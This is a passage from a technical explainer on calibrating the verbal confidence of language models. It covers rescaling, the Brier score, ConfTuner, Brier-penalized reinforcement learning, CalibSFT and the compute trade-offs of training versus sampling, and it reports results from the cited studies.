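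The formula can't correct a stated 100%, which stays at 100% whatever τ is. This matters in practice because Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for most of its answers in Dai and Wang's tests. A developer can instead replace each stated number with the measured accuracy of the answers given that number, as Tian and colleagues did with phrases. If 140 of 200 graded answers at 95% are right, 95% becomes 70%, with a standard error of about 3 points. This method needs only the stated number and the grade for each answer, although Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *ConfTuner* that existing calibration methods can't be used directly on stated confidence.

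### A score stuck at 95%

If a model states 95% for every answer, rescaling corrects its ECE but leaves every answer with the same score, as with Model A in the worked example at the start.

AUROC stays the same under any rescaling f that always gives a higher number a higher result. For a right answer with score s⁺ and a wrong one with score s⁻,

$$f(s^+) > f(s^-) \iff s^+ > s^-$$

and two equal scores remain equal, so every pair counts as it did before. Replacing each number with its measured accuracy doesn't always preserve the order. If answers at 90% happen to be right more often than answers at 95% in a small graded sample, the two groups swap places, and the ranking may get worse on new questions.

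Separating answers tied at 95% requires new information, which can come from the probabilities of the other numbers the model might have written, from another sample, or from training.

Rescaling also assumes that a stated 95% will correspond to the same accuracy on new questions. If that accuracy drops from 70% to 40% on a new kind of question, the corrected score is still 70%, which is 30 points too high. Presenting the answer as the user's lowers stated confidence without any graded questions, but it also can't guarantee the right level on a new task.

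### Teaching GPT-3 to state its accuracy

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) introduced the idea of training a language model to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each paired with the model's answer and a confidence equal to GPT-3's accuracy on 100 questions of the same type. These confidence labels could be poor for individual questions. For example, an easy product such as 10 × 10 would get a low confidence if GPT-3 usually failed at multiplying two-digit numbers.

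They tested the model on two other kinds of arithmetic. One set had questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, and the other required multiplication and division. GPT-3's answers stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't measure any effect on accuracy. The table shows Brier scores.

| Method | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Trained stated number | 0.220 | 0.155 |
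| Trained P(True) | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Best constant from the training questions | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Rescaling a score that never varies would produce the constant. The constant was 31 points off on the questions with several right answers, where GPT-3's median accuracy across question types was 65%, compared with 21% in training. The trained number adjusted better to this change but was still too low. On multiplication and division, where accuracy had changed less, the trained number did no better than the constant and worse than both scores that use token probabilities.

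Lin and colleagues also found that putting 50 examples in the prompt gave almost the same calibration as training on 10,000. They regarded their training method as less principled than reinforcement learning with a reward for honest probabilities.

### Why a squared penalty favours honesty

The Brier score provides such a reward, since its expected penalty is smallest for an honest estimate. If p is the true chance that an answer is right and q is the confidence the model states, the expected penalty splits into two parts:

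$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p - 2pq + q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The stated confidence affects only the (q − p)² term, which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. For p = 0.6, stating 95% gives an expected penalty of 0.24 + 0.35² = 0.3625, while stating 60% gives 0.24.

Without the square, the penalty would encourage exaggeration. Suppose the penalty were 1 − q for a right answer and q for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time would then receive an average penalty of 0.48 if it stated 60%, but only 0.40 if it stated 100%. PPO-C's adjustment to the reward also favours extreme numbers.

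To use the Brier penalty, the developer only has to grade each answer as right or wrong. They don't need to know p, because the penalties average out to the formula above over many similar questions.

### ConfTuner

Li and colleagues apply the penalty to every number the model could have written, weighted by its probability:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=0}^{100} P(i)\left(c - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

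Here P(i) is the probability of writing i, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model gives 80% probability to writing 95 and 20% to writing 60, and its answer is wrong. The loss is 0.8 × 0.9025 + 0.2 × 0.36, or about 0.79, and shifting probability from 95 to 60 would lower the loss. Over many examples, the loss is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest the true chance that its answer is right.

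The training used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and one answer per question. It took four minutes on four graphics processors (GPUs). The table shows averages over HotpotQA and four other question sets.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 | 56.7% → 56.1% |
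| Ministral-8B | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 | 53.9% → 53.3% |

Calibration and ranking improved, while accuracy fell slightly. But Llama's P(True), without any training, had an average AUROC of 0.669, almost the same as ConfTuner's 0.674. Li and colleagues conclude that ConfTuner outperforms P(True), mainly because P(True) had a much higher ECE (0.343). A developer with access to token probabilities could correct much of that error by rescaling P(True) on the same 2,000 graded questions.

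The choice of training questions mattered too. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on school mathematics instead, the model stated lower confidence everywhere but got no better at distinguishing right trivia answers from wrong ones. Its ECE on HotpotQA still fell from 0.480 to 0.231, but its AUROC there was 0.655, below the original model's 0.688, and its AUROC on TriviaQA stayed at about 0.60.

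ConfTuner can also help users of closed models, which they can't train. The trained Llama model's confidence in GPT-4o's answers had an ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

### Adding the penalty to reinforcement learning

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier penalty:

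$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The reward favours the answer most likely to be right. A model that accurately states its chance p of being right gets an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², while one that gives a certainly wrong answer and states 0% avoids any penalty but gets a reward of 0. With a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to reward honest probabilities, the deliberately wrong answer can get the higher reward. At p = 0.5, for example, the expected reward for an honest attempt would be 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, compared with 0 for the wrong answer.

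Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with accompanying paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to create real uncertainty. The table compares the results on HotpotQA and six question sets outside the training data. The classifier is a separate language model they trained to predict whether an answer is right.

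| Score | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Stated number, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Classifier, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Answer probability, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
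| Stated number, Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward scores like one that always states 100% confidence, with an ECE equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.50. Rescaling its stated confidence to 63% would bring its ECE on HotpotQA close to zero, so ranking on other questions is better evidence for the new reward than the drop in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03. On those questions, the new reward gave an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the answer's probability, which had ranked slightly better on HotpotQA. Calibration transferred less well, with an ECE seven times as large on the other questions as on HotpotQA.

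In a version for mathematics, the new reward reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. Calibration improved further when the model first learned from 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis, but its accuracy on other subjects fell substantially, possibly because it forgot some of what it knew. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward and adds confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

### Giving the model more numbers to try

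Reinforcement learning rewards only the numbers that a model actually writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, argue that a model that almost always writes the same few numbers therefore has little to learn from. If πᵢ is the probability of writing number i, uᵢ its expected reward and ū the average reward over all numbers, the push towards that number is

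$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model writes either 95 or 60. If it writes 60 only 1% of the time, the push towards 60 is about 0.0012. If it writes each number half the time, the push is about 0.031, roughly 25 times as strong. A low probability of writing 60 also slows ConfTuner's training, even though its loss includes every number, whether or not the model writes it.

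Wang and colleagues add a training stage called CalibSFT before reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 answers to each training question and grade them.
2. Give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If the success rate is 60%, right answers get 80% and wrong ones get 30%.
3. Select equally many examples for each target, so that low numbers are as common as high ones.
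4. Train the model to write the target after every answer, but to imitate the reasoning only when the answer is right.

In the example, the targets average 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, which matches the success rate, but training on them also teaches the model to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Selecting the same number of examples for each target changes this average, which Wang and colleagues accept to get a wider range of numbers.

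The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight sets of other questions. "Brier reward" is Damani and colleagues' method.

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Other: accuracy | Other: ECE | Other: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
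| Brier reward | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then Brier reward | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT also improved average ECE and AUROC for four other reinforcement learning methods. After training with the Brier reward alone, the three most common numbers made up 68% of the model's replies in mathematics, compared with 21% when CalibSFT came first.

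The crowding of the numbers slows learning but doesn't prevent it, since the Brier reward alone raised AUROC in mathematics from 0.719 to 0.824. But Wang and colleagues saw no improvement in AUROC on the answers sampled during training, possibly because the reward mainly taught the model to judge how difficult a question is. The training batches contained only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so recognising very easy or very hard questions would have helped less there.

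Wang and colleagues also measured the share of answers a system could keep while guaranteeing, with 95% confidence, a maximum error rate. In mathematics, with a limit of 10%, CalibSFT raised this share from 31% to 63% for the Brier reward. On the other questions, none of the five reinforcement learning methods could keep any answers, even with a limit of 20%. With CalibSFT, they could keep 17% to 23%, compared with 55% for a perfect ranking.

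### Training one reply to replace many samples

A developer can also train a model to predict how often it would answer a question correctly if sampled repeatedly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried this with Gemma 3 4B. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each and was then trained to state a confidence for each question based on how many of its answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

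The preregistered attempt used only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. Nearly all the targets were therefore high, and the model learned to state 95% regardless of the question. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. A later variant, not preregistered, used all 2,000 questions and raised AUROC to 0.774. When the researcher shuffled the targets among the questions, AUROC was 0.501, so the gain came from the targets and not from practising the format.

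The trained model gave a confidence of either 5% or 95% for almost every answer. Answers given 95% were right 77% of the time and those given 5% were right 22% of the time, so the numbers still needed rescaling. Accuracy on trivia also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. A linear classifier on the original model's activations had an AUROC of 0.805 without changing any answers, so it is a better choice for a developer with access to the activations.

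The paper compares the 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" among ten samples, but it computes that score by counting how many samples match the answer key, which a user wouldn't have. The model got all ten samples right or all ten wrong on 85% of the training questions, so ten graded attempts predict whether another attempt will be right. A measure of actual agreement would give the same top score to ten identical wrong answers as to ten identical right ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show that one reply recovered most of the information sampling could provide.

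Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, did train models on real agreement. They sampled 20 answers to each of about 560,000 factual questions and had another model judge whether these matched the main answer. As with P(IK), a small added output computes the confidence score from the model's internal state before it answers, so the model doesn't write its confidence as text. The researchers then adjusted this score using questions with graded answers. The table shows AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five datasets used in training and five new ones.

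| Score | Graded training questions | Training datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, 20 samples | 0 | 0.736 | 0.702 |
| Trained on agreement | 0 | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| Trained on grades | 1,000 | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| Trained on agreement, then grades | 1,000 | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| Trained on agreement, then grades | 560,000 | 0.865 | 0.858 |

Training on agreement alone nearly matched sampling, and adding 1,000 graded questions clearly beat it. The grades supply information that agreement lacks. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where questions require combining facts, agreement was barely better than chance at 0.554, while training with 1,000 grades reached 0.821. On TriviaQA, agreement still did slightly better, at 0.902 to 0.875.

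The new datasets were also mostly short factual questions based on Wikipedia, so they are an easy test of transfer. Because the score is produced before the answer, it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

### Whether training is worth the cost

A trained score can match sampling with less computation per question. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence after CalibSFT and the Brier reward had an AUROC of 0.863 from one reply. With the Brier reward alone, the AUROC was 0.854 when the most common of several answers, usually four, was chosen by vote and its stated confidence was averaged. Several samples are still better for someone who needs the most accurate answers, because voting raised accuracy from 65.3% to 70.9%, while a single reply after CalibSFT was right 67.2% of the time.

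The training has to save many samples to make up for the computation it uses. Collecting 50 answers per question took Wang and colleagues about 147 GPU-hours, and running CalibSFT and reinforcement learning for 200 steps each would take another 131. At their collection speed, the same computation could generate about 3.5 million answers. If the better score replaces one extra sample per question, training starts to save computation after about 3.5 million questions. Sampling 10 answers per training question instead of 50 would cut the collection to 32 GPU-hours.

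Ni and colleagues generated about 12 million short answers. Using two samples per question instead of twenty would have reduced this to 1.7 million, with almost no loss in AUROC after training with 1,000 grades. Developers who already use reinforcement learning to improve accuracy can add the Brier penalty with little extra work, because they grade the answers anyway.

Sampling is usually cheaper than training for a small number of questions or a closed model, and rescaling can correct the calibration of the sampled score. Training makes more sense for an open model that will answer many questions of a familiar kind. The developer should compare accuracy before and after training, test the score on questions from outside the training data, and repeat the training when the model is replaced.
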